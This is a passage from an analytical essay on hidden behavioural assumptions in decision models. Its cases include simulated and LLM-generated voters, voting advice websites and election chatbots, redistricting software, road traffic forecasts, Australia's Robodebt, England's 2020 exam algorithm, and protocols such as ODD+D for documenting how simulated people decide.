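Finally, an agent's favoured areas never change. It learns which projects to back, but a good proposal for a food bank can't lead it to start favouring welfare. Adams and colleagues have fixed voters' preferences for causes instead of their preferences for projects. This is probably an improvement, because someone's concern for the environment is likely to last longer than their opinion of a particular garden. But a reader who sees that the model "includes" preference formation may wrongly suppose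 that its voters can change their minds about what matters. After the vote, the researchers in Aarau asked people whether their preferences had changed now that they were better informed, and the answers would help to show how much this limitation matters.

### Why cheap projects look like a good bet

Adams and colleagues present the move towards cheaper projects as something their agents discovered. Readers can use the published formula to work out how much of that move was already built into the assumptions, but the article does not include this calculation.

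Two of the projects on Aarau's ballot were a "wild bees' paradise" for 20,000 francs and one called "Processing birth" for 5,000. Suppose that both fit a voter's favoured areas equally well. The only remaining difference in value is the logarithm of cost, and

log(20,000) / log(5,000) ≈ 1.16.

The bees' paradise costs four times as much as the cheap project but is worth only 1.16 times as much to the agent. The agent's expected reward is a project's value multiplied by its chance of winning, so the cheap project has the higher expected reward if it is more than 1.16 times as likely to win. If value rose in proportion to cost, it would have to be more than four times as likely to win. The last column of the table shows the chance the cheap project would need if the bees' paradise had a 20% chance.

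| How value depends on cost | Value of the 20,000-franc project relative to the 5,000-franc one | Chance of winning above which the cheap project is the better bet |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 20% |
| Logarithm of cost in francs | 1.16 | 23% |
| Logarithm of cost in thousands of francs | 1.86 | 37% |
| In proportion to cost | 4 | 80% |

The top and bottom rows show the two formulas for benefit that the council's software could use. The logarithm is in practice very close to ignoring cost altogether, though it looks like a compromise between the two. Under it, the most expensive project on the ballot, a 25,000-franc water playground, is worth only 1.63 times as much as the cheapest, which cost 500 francs.

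The third row shows that the formula for what voters want depends on the units of the currency, which it shouldn't. Measuring cost in thousands of francs raises the threshold from 1.16 to 1.86, even though the projects are the same. It would also give the 800-franc herb garden a negative value, even to a keen gardener.

Under equal shares, cheap projects easily clear a threshold of 1.16. Each Aarau voter starts with 29.4 francs, so a 5,000-franc project needs at least 171 supporters and a 20,000-franc one needs 682, before any completion step raises everyone's share. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* (Maharjan, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2024) compared counting rules on 811 sets of real ballots and found that equal shares tends to fund more projects than the greedy rule, including less popular ones. Agents who want to back winners and barely care about size will move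 towards cheap projects.

The finding may still be true. Many residents might well prefer four small projects to one large one, and cheap projects do have an advantage under equal shares. But the simulation is poor evidence that residents would gain by backing them, because it assumes that they lose very little when a small project replaces a large one. Adams and colleagues have published their code, so someone could rerun the model with value proportional to cost and see whether the agents still prefer cheap projects. Without the formula, readers would have had to take the finding on trust, which supports the article's own ethical requirement.

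### Earlier simulated voters

The complaint about complete rankings is aimed at models such as simulations of repeated voting, in which voters see the result so far and can change their ballots before the final count. *Restricted Manipulation in Iterative Voting* (Grandi, Loreggia and colleagues, 2013) limited voters to simple changes that need little information. Under most voting rules, the candidate who beats every rival head to head then won more often than when everyone voted only once. The voters change their ballots tactically, but their rankings of the candidates stay the same.

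*Consensus-based Participatory Budgeting for Legitimacy* (Majumdar and Pournaras, 2023) describes a later simulation by Stéphane Airiau and colleagues in which agents learn from experience. After each round, an agent's reward depends on how high the winner is in its ranking. Adams and colleagues mention that Asimina Mertzani and colleagues simulated an ancient Athenian practice using agents that also gain from the well-being of the whole population.

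Majumdar and Pournaras replaced rankings with impact areas two years before the study of Aarau and Toulouse. They simulated 50 to 100 voters in each of three Polish districts, who had to agree on a set of projects that fitted the budget. The simulated voters started from real ballots, then repeatedly exchanged their best options with randomly chosen neighbours. An option became more attractive to a voter when neighbours recommended it.

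| Simulation | What the voters want | What they know |
|---|---|---|
| Grandi and colleagues | A winner high in their own fixed ranking | Enough to make a few simple changes |
| Airiau and colleagues | A winner high in their own fixed ranking | How well their earlier votes turned out |
| Majumdar and Pournaras | What their district has proposed and funded in the past, and what neighbours recommend | The best options of a few neighbours |
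| Adams and colleagues | To have voted for winning projects in their favoured areas | How well up to 400 earlier votes turned out |

In the Polish simulation, the reward for each project comes from how often its district proposed and funded similar ones in earlier years, so a district that never had a health project is assumed not to want one. A footnote discloses the assumption that preferences for such projects persist, unlike preferences for infrastructure, which people may no longer want once they have it. This disclosure is useful because a district that has just built a playground may want something else next.

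The article mentions less prominently that every voter in a district receives the same reward from past projects. Majumdar and Pournaras found that the voters could reach consensus, and they regard overlap between that consensus and the winners under equal shares as a sign that equal shares is legitimate. But agents with largely the same goal ought to agree in the end, so their agreement is little evidence of whether real neighbours who want different things would.

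The two studies also make different assumptions about cost. In the Polish simulation, a project's reward is

σ(area score) + tanh(cost / budget),

where the first term lies between 0.5 and 1 if σ is the usual S-shaped logistic function. With Aarau's budget, a 20,000-franc project would be worth between 1.25 and 1.47 times as much as a 5,000-franc one that served the same areas, compared with 1.16 times in the later study. Neither article explains its choice. Two of the three people who wrote the later article also wrote the earlier one, so even the same modellers can make this choice differently from one study to the next, and readers should be told why.

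### Voters simulated by language models

In these simulations, a formula defines what the voters want, and readers can inspect it. Some researchers now replace the formula with a language model. They describe a person in words and ask the model how that person would vote. They can easily publish the description, but the model's assumptions about such people come from its training data, and nobody has written them down.

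In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) tested whether AI could vote on behalf of people who would otherwise stay at home. They used models that are now long out of date, such as GPT-3.5. For 505 Aarau voters who had answered the survey, they gave the model details such as age, education, political views and the kinds of project the person supported, and asked it to fill in a ballot. They then checked how many of the person's preferences between pairs of projects the model had reproduced. In American presidential elections the average match was 84.5%, but with only two options a coin toss would be right about half the time, and the model was often told which party the person supported. For the real Aarau ballot, which had 33 projects, the match was 5.68%.

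The winning projects matched much better than the individual ballots. Under equal shares and a similar proportional rule, the AI and human results matched by about 70% on average. Majumdar and colleagues explain that projects of low or medium cost need so little support under equal shares that they tend to win even when the ballots change. A council that checked only the list of winners could therefore miss the software's mistakes on individual ballots and conclude that it predicted residents' votes accurately.

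Majumdar and colleagues state which facts they gave the model. They also explain that they chose people "likely to abstain" by looking for signs of low political engagement, weak digital skills or little trust in institutions. But all of these people had voted, so the study assumes that residents who stay at home resemble disengaged residents who vote, which may not be true. The researchers could not see how the model got from "supports projects for families" to four points for a particular playground, and could only look for patterns in its errors afterwards. They found, for example, that supporting projects for the elderly was associated with a worse match.

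*Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues, 2026) uses ten facts about each of 3,880 Czech survey respondents to reconstruct the country's 2021 parliamentary election. One profile describes a 43-year-old man in a small municipality near Prague, employed full-time, with an average standard of living and not much interest in politics. From each profile, a language model estimates the probability that the person voted and the probability that they chose each party. Multiplying the two and adding up over all respondents gives the simulated result. The best models were wrong by about 2.5 percentage points per party on average, similar to good opinion polls.

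The models had already learned the election result. When Neruda and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for it directly, the average error was 0.5 points, so describing 3,880 voters made the answer worse. They report this clearly and say they aim to study what the models have absorbed about Czech society, not to forecast elections. Their claim that the models recovered the country's two political blocs "without any access to electoral statistics" is less convincing, because a model that can recite the result was clearly trained on some.

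The article is unusually open about its assumptions. It assumes that a short description can represent a person without the wording affecting the answer, and that errors about individuals mostly cancel out when added together. Neruda and colleagues warn that the errors will not cancel out if the training data favours some political views over others.

They say less about an assumption that follows from the method, that people with the same profile vote the same way throughout a campaign. This again treats preferences as fixed, but this time no formula shows the assumption. A voter's age, education and district hardly change between September and October. Yet according to a Czech panel study they cite, about 370,000 people moved from one opposition coalition to another in the last phase of the 2021 campaign. A model with information about the election result can give these people's final votes,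 but nothing in their profiles would show that they had recently changed their minds.

In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) simulated the 2024 American presidential election on a much larger scale. They described about 330,000 voters by state, five demographic attributes and recent social-media posts, and had a model estimate the probability that each would choose Kamala Harris over Donald Trump. They then averaged these probabilities within each state. The simulation called 47 of 51 contests correctly, counting the District of Columbia as one. A forecast that every state would vote as it had in 2020 would have got 45 right, because only six changed hands. The model also dates from 2026, so its training data very probably included the result.

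In all four mistakes, the simulation gave Harris a state that Trump won. Every version that Duan and colleagues tried overestimated the Democratic vote share, by two to six points on average. In one version, which used a different model and only demographic information, liberal Republicans defected to Harris about twice as often as conservative Democrats did to Trump. The researchers did not choose that ratio, but it is still a behavioural assumption, and it matters a great deal to anyone who uses simulated voters to plan a campaign or test a policy.

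The study's design makes other assumptions openly. Every simulated voter votes, and nobody supports a third candidate. It also treats a model's confidence about one person as the share of similar people who would vote that way, but the two can differ. If 55% of farmers in some county support Trump, a model may be 90% sure that any one of them does, since Trump is the better guess each time. Averaging these answers gives the right winner but greatly exaggerates the margin. Duan and colleagues found this pattern in a separate test of Jev, a commercial model that chooses between options without writing text. It picked the most likely option every time, but gave it an average probability of 89% when the true figure was 36%. They suggest that this difference between picking the most likely option and estimating its probability explains why their election simulation called most states correctly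 but had errors in vote share about twice as large as those of an older method.

Modellers who use language models can test for the assumptions that matter to their users, even though they can't list every assumption in the training data. They can ask the model directly for the election result, as Neruda and colleagues did, to check whether it is predicting the result or has memorised it. They can report which side the model's past errors favoured. Neruda and colleagues also suggest giving the model two profiles that differ in a single detail, such as education, and measuring how the predicted vote changes. A council that uses simulated residents could publish the result of such a test: "When we changed only a resident's age from 35 to 70, the predicted chance of voting for the playground fell from 60% to 15%." Grandparents who take children to the playground every week could then tell the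 council that the software is wrong about them.

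## Reports on tools in use and the behaviour they assumed

A mistake in a simulated election can harm people only once someone acts on it. Voters, mapmakers, road planners, benefit officials and examiners have acted on software built on assumptions about how people behave. For some of these tools, an inquiry or a court later established who had known about the assumption, so we can ask whether telling more people would have changed the outcome.

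### Voting advice websites

Garzia, Marschall and colleagues (2026) report in *Voting Advice Applications* that voting advice websites have appeared in more than 80 countries, and that Germans used one such website, Wahl-O-Mat, about 26 million times before the 2025 federal election. They cite a review of 22 studies which found that these websites affect both turnout and party choice, though the size of the effect varied a lot between studies.

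Most voting advice websites assume that people want to vote for the party or candidate whose policies are closest to their own. Tikkala (2024), in *The Nordic Theory of Voting Advice Applications*, points out that party loyalty, income and a candidate's personality also matter. Tikkala, who produced the Finnish public broadcaster's website in 2023, also describes assumptions built into particular sites. Two Danish newspapers' joint website didn't let users skip questions, and so assumed that everybody had an opinion on every question. Norway's public broadcaster worked out the parties' positions from their past behaviour, which assumes that those positions don't change.

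The formula that compares answers contains an assumption too. Smartvote, the main Swiss website, turns answers into numbers: on policy questions, "no" is 0, "rather no" 25, "rather yes" 75 and "yes" 100. Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues (2025), in *Recommender Systems for Democracy*, give its formula for the distance between a voter and a candidate:

d = √ Σₜ (wₜ × (vₜ − cₜ))²

Here vₜ and cₜ are the voter's and the candidate's answers to question t, and wₜ is the weight the voter gives it, normally 1. Smartvote recommends the candidates with the smallest distance. Suppose a voter answers "yes" to four questions. Anna answers "rather yes" to all four, while Ben answers "yes" to three and "rather no" to the last.

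| How the website compares answers | Anna | Ben | Better match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square the differences, add them up and take the root (Smartvote) | 50 | 75 | Anna |
| Add up the differences (Wahl-O-Mat) | 100 | 75 | Ben |
| Count identical answers (the Dutch StemWijzer) | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | Ben |

Squaring makes one large disagreement count for more than several small ones. Some voters do feel that way, but others would much prefer Ben.

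Smartvote also lets voters mark a question as more important, which gives it a weight of 2. The formula squares the weight along with the difference, so the question counts four times as much. If the voter marks two of the questions on which Ben agrees, Anna's distance rises to 79 and Ben becomes the better match. If marking a question only doubled its squared difference, Anna's distance would be 61 and she would stay ahead. Smartvote lists the weights on its "About" page but not next to the questions, and a voter who found them there would still need the formula to learn that a weight of 2 makes a question count four times as much.

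Berdoz and colleagues reran Smartvote's recommendations with the answers that voters and candidates gave before the 2023 Swiss election. Changing the formula altered how often a party appeared among the top recommendations by up to 105%, and changing the weights altered it by about 15%. Choosing the questions that best suited a party increased its appearances by up to 261%. These are relative changes, so a 261% increase would take a party from 2% of recommendations to about 7%. The researchers picked the questions after seeing how people had answered, which questionnaire writers can't do, so the 261% is better read as an upper limit than as a typical effect.

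They also compared the formulas on several tests, all using Smartvote's data:

| Formula | Voters whose top match was their preferred party | Largest gain for any one party, compared with the median formula | Average change in a party's recommendations if all its candidates soften their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartvote's | 41.0% | +40.7% | +207% |
| Wahl-O-Mat's | 41.8% | +24.4% | +46% |
| StemWijzer's | 35.7% | +7.8% | −36% |

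Smartvote's and Wahl-O-Mat's formulas would look almost the same in an accuracy report, yet they treat parties quite differently. A party's gain relative to the median formula doesn't prove bias, because that formula isn't a neutral standard. The last column shows a more worrying problem with Smartvote's formula. Candidates who change every "yes" to "rather yes" avoid large disagreements and so appear in many more people's results. The formula works as intended only if candidates answer honestly and don't adapt to it.

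Some Finnish candidates did adapt. Tikkala recounts that in 2019 the website of the newspaper *Helsingin Sanomat* favoured parties whose candidates all gave the same answers. A small party exploited this by coordinating its candidates' answers, and the newspaper had to change the algorithm after launch. Researchers had criticised Finnish media companies for not fully disclosing how they matched voters with candidates, so incomplete disclosure had not prevented gaming. The newspaper later published its code. Publishing the method earlier might have led an outsider to report the weakness, or shown more parties how to exploit it.

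Researchers have asked for openness about these assumptions since at least 2013, when about 30 political scientists met in Lausanne and drew up minimum standards for websites known as voting advice applications (VAAs). *A normative set of criteria to increase political competence* (Padilla and colleagues, 2021) quotes the relevant articles of their Lausanne Declaration. Article 5.1 states the assumption that agreement on issues measures how close a voter is to a party, and adds, "Ideally, VAAs make this presumption visible." Under article 5.4, developers should document the matching algorithm and explain it clearly to users, and under article 4.2 they should check that the design doesn't systematically favour anyone.

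These demands are modest, since a website could meet article 5.4 by explaining its formula without mentioning that another formula would give a different answer. Marschall, Fivaz and colleagues, in *Quality Standards of Voting Advice Applications*, call the declaration largely outdated, although it remains the only attempt at a general quality standard.

Voting advice websites have been uneven in disclosing their assumptions. Stockinger, Maas and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthiness of voting advice applications in Europe*, examined the public documentation of seven such websites. Two Swedish websites explained the limits of voting on issues alone, while Smartvote and the Dutch Kieskompas described their results as unbiased. *Helsingin Sanomat* and one of the Swedish websites had published their code, but many of their design decisions were clear only to people who could read it. Stockinger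 and colleagues ask developers to disclose the values and assumptions behind their tools. They looked only at easily available public information, so they may have missed explanations that developers gave in academic articles.

None of these studies shows that a formula changed the result of an election, but disclosure could easily matter to an individual voter. Fossen and Van Der Brink (2016), in *When using Voter Advice Applications, citizens should be aware*, argue that users should know that these websites reflect their developers' presuppositions. That general warning gives voters little to act on. It would help more to show a second result, such as "If we counted identical answers instead, your best match would be Ben."

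Such a comparison is harder with chatbots because they have no fixed formula. Before the 2025 election, Germans could ask two AI tools, Wahl.Chat and WAHLWEISE, where the parties stood. Both looked up passages in party manifestos and had a language model write the answer. In *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025) asked both tools about five parties' positions on the 38 statements in Wahl-O-Mat, phrasing each question in two ways. Wahl.Chat's answers differed from the parties' own answers in 25% of cases, and in 5.5% they were the exact opposite. WAHLWEISE's answers differed in 54% of cases.

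Both tools often inferred a party's position from something it had written on a related subject. Wahl.Chat concluded from the liberal FDP's support for climate-friendly heating that the party might oppose new heaters that run entirely on fossil fuels, but the FDP had told Wahl-O-Mat that it would allow them. WAHLWEISE's answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. It often chose "neutral" when the researchers offered that option, but tended to answer no when they asked only whether the party agreed. Switching to the second wording changed its answer from agreement or neutrality to disagreement for 99 of the 190 combinations of party and statement.

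Some of these differences are not plain errors, because the yes-or-no question left little room for a neutral answer. Both tools also used language models that are now out of date. But WAHLWEISE's website promised voters they could be sure of choosing the party that truly represented their interests. A label such as "The manifesto does not mention this, so the answer is a guess" would have given voters a reason to check.

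### Redistricting software and the 2025 Texas map

In the United States, politicians in many states draw the boundaries of the districts that elect members of Congress. Redistricting software lets them move a boundary and immediately see how the new district would have voted in a past election. The program stores the results for each precinct, the small area served by one polling place, and adds them up. If Rᵢ and Dᵢ are the Republican and Democratic votes in precinct i, the Republican lead in a new district is

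(Σ Rᵢ − Σ Dᵢ) / (Σ Rᵢ + Σ Dᵢ),

summed over all the precincts inside it. This describes the past accurately. Used as a forecast, it assumes that the same people will turn out and vote the same way, whoever the candidates are.

The assumption matters most when a party spreads its voters thinly to win more seats. Suppose a state has ten equal districts and the two parties are level statewide. Under the old map, Republicans lead by 20 points in six districts and trail by 30 in four. Under a new map, they lead by 10 in eight and trail by 40 in two. Rerunning last year's votes under the new map gives Republicans two more seats. But if the margin in every district moves 12 points towards the Democrats, Republicans would keep all six seats under the old map and lose all eight under the new one.

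In a district with 55,000 Republican voters and 45,000 Democratic ones, the seat changes hands if a fifth of the Republicans stay at home, even if nobody changes their mind.

Texas redrew its congressional map in 2025 to give Republicans five more seats. Flanigan and Volić write that the Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that federal courts cannot hear complaints about partisan maps, and that in 2026 it sharply limited the use of the Voting Rights Act to protect minority representation. Adam Kincaid, the Republican strategist who drew the Texas map, testified in federal court in 2025 that he had used partisan data and not racial data. Press analyses that summer found that Donald Trump would have carried 30 of the plan's 38 districts in 2024, each by at least 10 points.

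In November 2026, Texas Republicans won only one of the five seats they had targeted and lost two they already held, for a net loss of one (Hammann and Birenbaum, 2026, *Texas Republicans’ gerrymander backfires as Democrats gain ground in U.S. House delegation*). Dallas suburbs and counties along the Mexican border moved to the Democrats (Ardary and Kite, 2026, *Five major takeaways from Texas’ 2026 midterm election results*). These results don't show how many people switched parties and how many Republicans stayed at home.

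*How Texas Republicans' 2025 congressional gerrymander fell short* (Birenbaum, 2026) calls the map a bet on Latino voters and quotes the mapmaker's aim of making the seats "winnable under the right circumstances", which suggests that the mapmaker expected votes to move and did not think they were fixed. The documented facts are that the mapmaker used partisan data, that the plan looked safe on the 2024 results, and that voters in 2026 behaved differently.

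Disclosure would probably have changed little, because any politician knows that voters can switch sides. The Republican members whose seats the map put at risk might have found it more useful to be told how many voters would have to switch to defeat them. A 10-point lead disappears if five voters in every hundred change sides. Some members might still have thought the risk worth taking.

### Road models with a fixed number of trips

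British road planners assumed for decades that a new road would not create new journeys. Their models started from a table of how many trips people made between each pair of places. The models could reroute drivers when a road opened, but the table stayed the same with or without the road. Lucas's objection from economics applies here, because building the road changes behaviour that the model holds fixed.

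The government openly set out the assumption in its own manuals, and objectors attacked it at public inquiries into new roads. Evidence against it had existed since at least the 1930s. In a survey of London's roads that decade, the engineer Charles Bressey reported that the new Great West Road had carried four and a half times as many vehicles as the old route as soon as it opened, while traffic on the old route had not fallen. The Department of Transport knew that roads could generate traffic but maintained that the amount was usually too small to matter.

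In 1994 the government's Standing Advisory Committee on Trunk Road Assessment (SACTRA) published *Trunk Roads and the Generation of Traffic*. It concluded that new roads can and do create extra traffic, probably quite extensively, though the amount varies widely. The effect matters most where roads are close to capacity, where people respond strongly to the cost of travel, and where a scheme greatly changes that cost.

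Phil Goodwin, a member of the committee, later summarised some of the evidence. Traffic on 151 improved roads was on average about 10% higher than forecasts that left out new trips. Traffic on 85 alternative routes that the improvements were meant to relieve was about 16% higher than forecast. It should have been no higher than forecast if drivers had only moved from those routes to the improved roads. Faster economic growth than forecast could explain part of both gaps, so the figures don't measure the new trips exactly.

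The committee also warned that a small amount of extra traffic can make a large difference to a road's value. Suppose 1,000 drivers take 30 minutes to cross a town at rush hour. If nobody else started driving, a new road would cut this to 20 minutes and save 10,000 minutes in total. But the faster journey attracts another 100 drivers, a 10% increase, and the extra congestion raises the time to 24 minutes. The original drivers now save 6,000 minutes. The new drivers would not have made a 30-minute trip but will make a 24-minute one, so each gains between zero and six minutes. Counting three minutes for each of them brings the total saving to 6,300 minutes, 37% less than if traffic had not grown.

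The department accepted the main findings and issued new guidance. It now expects modellers to let the number of trips respond to a scheme, and allows a fixed number only in some cases, such as a small scheme costing less than about £5 million or a road with no congestion to relieve. Modellers who want to assume a fixed number therefore have to show that doing so does little harm.

Disclosure alone had not been enough here. Specialists had known about the assumption for years, and the department had an answer ready. The practice changed because an official committee collected the evidence and could not easily be ignored. But the committee, and the objectors before it, could challenge the assumption only because they knew about it.

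### Robodebt and steady earnings

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly earned too much to qualify. Australians on benefits reported their income every two weeks, and their payment depended on what they had earned in that fortnight. From 2015, the government compared these reports with annual income figures from the tax office. If the figures didn't match and the person did not reply or could not produce old payslips, the software divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

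This method assumes steady earnings. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. The student truthfully reports no income while on benefits. The software spreads the A$13,000 over 26 fortnights and calculates earnings of A$500 in each. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, the student appears to owe A$175 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$2,275 in total, but actually owes nothing.

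Averaging income was especially unsuitable for the people it was applied to. People who claim benefits for only part of a year usually do so because their income changed. If officials had been required to write "we assume that claimants earn the same amount every fortnight" in an assumptions log, they might well have noticed the problem.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in 2023 and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that lawyers in the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. Yet the proposal that went to Cabinet the following year did not explain that the scheme would rely on averaging or need a change in the law, so the ministers who approved the scheme did not get a proper account of this assumption.

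Disclosure to Cabinet might well have changed the outcome, because ministers would have had to abandon averaging, ask Parliament to legalise it, or knowingly approve an unlawful scheme. Public disclosure had much less effect. Journalists and campaigners explained averaging in early 2017, and people who had received false debts described them in detail, but the government continued the scheme for almost three more years.

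In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level and the government didn't appeal, so the ruling was of little use to anyone else, and most recipients still had no public ruling that bound the government. The government didn't concede Carney's point until November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato.

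In a 2021 judgment approving an earlier settlement, Justice Bernard Murphy said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, and a court approved that settlement in June 2026. The scheme's total cost to the government is more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

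Compensation for about 125,000 people will be exempt from tax and from income tests for benefits, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Parliament passed the necessary bill in September 2026 (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The company that financed the lawsuit was still disputing its own payment in August, Caulfield (2026) reported in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*.

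### England's 2020 exam grades

Robodebt's officials concealed an assumption, but England's exam regulator, Ofqual, published one at length and still had to withdraw its algorithm. After the government cancelled the 2020 exams because of the pandemic, Ofqual asked teachers to estimate each pupil's grade and to rank the pupils in each subject. It expected the estimates to be too generous overall, so for larger groups of pupils it used the rankings instead, with an algorithm to set how many of each grade a school would get.

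For each school, subject and grade, the algorithm calculated

P = C + r × (q − p).

C is the share of the school's pupils who had received the grade in recent years. The term q is the share of the 2020 group predicted to get the grade based on their earlier exam results, p is the same prediction for the earlier groups, and r is the fraction of the 2020 pupils whose earlier results were available. Suppose that for an A, C is 10%, q is 14%, p is 12% and r is 0.9. Then 10 + 0.9 × (14 − 12), or 11.8%, of the school's pupils would get an A. The software then assigned the grades from the top of the teachers' ranking down.

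The tool assumed that pupils would have performed like earlier pupils at the same school, after allowing for differences between the two groups' earlier results. This is quite reasonable for forecasting the results of large groups, but much harder to defend to an exceptional pupil at a school where nobody had ever got the top grade. Very small groups kept their teachers' estimates because there were too few past results to be reliable. This helped schools with small classes, many of them private.

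Ofqual consulted on its general approach in April and announced its main decisions in May. In July, Parliament's Education Committee urged it to publish the full model in time for outsiders to examine it. Ofqual published the 319-page technical report on 13 August, the day pupils received their A-level results. About 39% of those grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. After protests across the country, Ofqual withdrew the calculated grades on 17 August and gave each pupil the higher of the teachers' estimate and the calculated grade.

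This case counts against the idea that disclosure makes people accept a tool. But acceptance isn't a good test of disclosure, since people who learn about an assumption may have good reason to reject it. The long report can't have caused most of the anger, because pupils could see that a C had replaced a predicted A without knowing the formula.

Publishing the full model in July might have prompted the same objections early enough to deal with them. Schools could have asked for a way to appeal on behalf of unusual pupils, and statisticians could have questioned the treatment of small classes. The Royal Statistical Society had offered Ofqual expert advisers, but they would not accept the confidentiality terms. Earlier publication might, however, only have made the protests start sooner. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which reviewed the episode in 2021, thought it was always going to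 be extremely difficult for grades from a model to win public confidence.

A clear statement such as "Your grade depends partly on how well other people did at your school in earlier years" would probably have satisfied few pupils, since this was exactly what they objected to. Ministers could have learned from disclosure how unpopular the assumption was, but disclosure could not have made the assumption fair to an outstanding pupil at a weak school. Ofqual needed a different method or a good system of appeals to treat such a pupil fairly.

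### What case reports can show

Governments set up royal commissions into software only after it has failed, so reports on individual tools are a poor guide to how often hidden assumptions cause harm. Suppose 1,000 tools are in use, 800 with hidden assumptions and 200 with published ones, and 1% of each group fails badly. Investigators will report on eight tools with hidden assumptions and two with published ones. A reader who sees only these reports might conclude that hidden assumptions cause failure, even though the failure rate is the same in both groups.

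Hindsight also makes these cases harder to judge, because a scheme's worst assumption looks obvious once the scheme has collapsed. An inquiry will find whoever warned about that assumption, but will seldom count the warnings that officials rightly ignored. Any claim about what disclosure would have changed is also a judgement about events that never happened. The case that it would have made a difference is fairly strong for Robodebt's Cabinet submission, because ministers would have faced a specific legal problem, but much weaker for the Texas map, where the people involved already understood the risk.

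Case reports are better evidence about how an assumption causes harm and who could have prevented it. The student's false debt follows from the arithmetic of averaging, no matter how many other government programs run smoothly. One clear case can also refute a general claim. Robodebt shows that public knowledge of an assumption doesn't reliably stop a government from using it, and the exam algorithm shows that people may reject a method even when it is published.

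To find out how common such problems are, researchers have to study tools that nobody has complained about. Goodwin compared forecasts with traffic counts for 151 roads, most of which never caused a scandal. Berdoz and colleagues tested Smartvote on ordinary users' answers in an election where nobody had alleged manipulation.

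## Methods for documenting assumptions about human behaviour

It is hard to list your own assumptions. A host who tells guests to "turn left at the old bank" may not notice that only locals know which building used to be a bank. A list of questions prepared by others helps because they have already thought about what modellers tend to leave out. Simulation researchers, policy analysts and machine-learning engineers have written such lists for different purposes, but surprisingly few of the questions are about what people want.

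### Describing simulated people

Early critics complained that agent-based models were described too poorly to evaluate. In 2006 the ecological modeller Volker Grimm and 27 colleagues responded with ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details), a standard format for describing a model. It has seven headings: the model's purpose, the things it represents, the order of events, the design concepts, the starting conditions, the input data, and the detailed equations. In *The ODD protocol*, Grimm, Berger and colleagues (2010) insist that modellers keep the same headings in the same order so that readers know where to look.

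A modeller describing the Aarau simulation would list voters and projects as what the model represents, and a repeating cycle of voting, counting, rewarding and adjusting as the order of events. Most assumptions about people would go under "design concepts", which include what agents aim for, what they know, and how they predict the results of their choices. In the original version of the protocol, the heading for agents' aims was "fitness", a term better suited to animals than to people. Grimm and colleagues reviewed 54 published uses and found that modellers had often skipped the concepts related to adaptive behaviour. They then renamed the heading "objectives" and added one for learning. *ODD 2020 Protocol* (2025), a guide to the latest version, defines objectives as how agents evaluate their alternatives.

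The ODD instructions recommend giving reasons but don't require them, so modellers can complete a description without explaining why anyone should believe it. *Good modelling practice* (2012), a conference abstract, reported that descriptions of human decisions in land-use models were often incomplete or incomprehensible, and that most modellers presented their rules as ad hoc. In *Describing human decisions in agent-based models*, Müller, Bohn and colleagues (2013) published an extension called ODD+D, with the extra D standing for decisions. The table paraphrases some of its questions and answers them for the Aarau simulation.

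| Question in ODD+D | Answer for the Aarau simulation |
|---|---|
| What assumptions lie behind the agents' decision model, and why did the modellers choose it? | Voters are self-interested, so nobody can object that a compromise isn't in their own interest |
| Do agents pursue an explicit objective? | Yes, the reward from winning projects that they voted for |
| How do they make decisions? | A neural network estimates the reward from each choice |
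| Do social norms or cultural values play a role? | No |
| How do agents allow for uncertainty? | They learn from experience how much reward a choice tends to bring |
| Do they change their decision rules with experience, individually or as a group? | Individually, over 400 rounds |
| What do they know, and can they be mistaken? | They know how their own earlier votes turned out, and their estimates can be wrong |
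| Does gathering information cost them anything? | No |

Other questions cover the role of time and place, how agents influence one another, and where the modeller's data came from. A modeller who works through the list will have to state most of the kinds of behavioural assumption that affect a simulated vote, including assumptions about what voters know, which modellers easily forget.

But the answers above don't show that an agent's favourite causes never change. The question about experience is about decision *rules*, so the modeller can truthfully reply that the agents learn. ODD+D also has no question about how the results would change if the agents made decisions differently.

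*FREIDA* (2023), which describes a method for building simulations from experts' knowledge, reports that modellers who use ODD or ODD+D often state their tests too vaguely for anyone to tell whether a model has passed. A partial remedy is to restate what experts want as conditions that are either true or false. In the paper's example of a simulation of criminal networks, police experts might want a model that is "usable in practice" for deciding whom to follow. The modeller could restate this as a requirement that the model correctly predict a gang leader's replacement in at least half of the case files. For software that predicts participatory budgeting votes, the condition might be "The software should name at least three-quarters of the winning projects in eight out of ten past votes."

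The modellers also ask experts how they expect the whole system to behave. They use expectations about short-term, local events to adjust the model and keep those about long-term, system-wide events to test it. This is useful when there is little data, but the experts may share the modellers' mistaken assumptions. For example, if the experts and modellers all wrongly believe that residents vote selfishly, a model with selfish voters will pass the test.

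### Whether the decision model fits the decision

In *Agent decision-making*, Wijermans, Scholz and colleagues (2023) focus more on whether agents suit the decision being modelled than on whether modellers describe them. They complain that researchers tend to represent people as perfectly informed and rational without discussing whether this is reasonable in the given case. It is sometimes reasonable, since a trading company that buys electricity every hour may act almost like a rational optimiser, but a family choosing a school does not. Wijermans and colleagues expect modellers to explain why their decision model fits, but not to prove that it is the best one.

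Their questions for the modeller include:

- Do people decide deliberately, or partly out of habit?
- Do they consider other people's outcomes as well as their own?
- Do past experiences or expectations about the future matter, and how far ahead do people look?
- Do people face this decision once, or repeatedly with a chance to correct mistakes?
- Which known biases, and which limits on people's resources, affect the decision?
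- Do people's decision rules stay the same?

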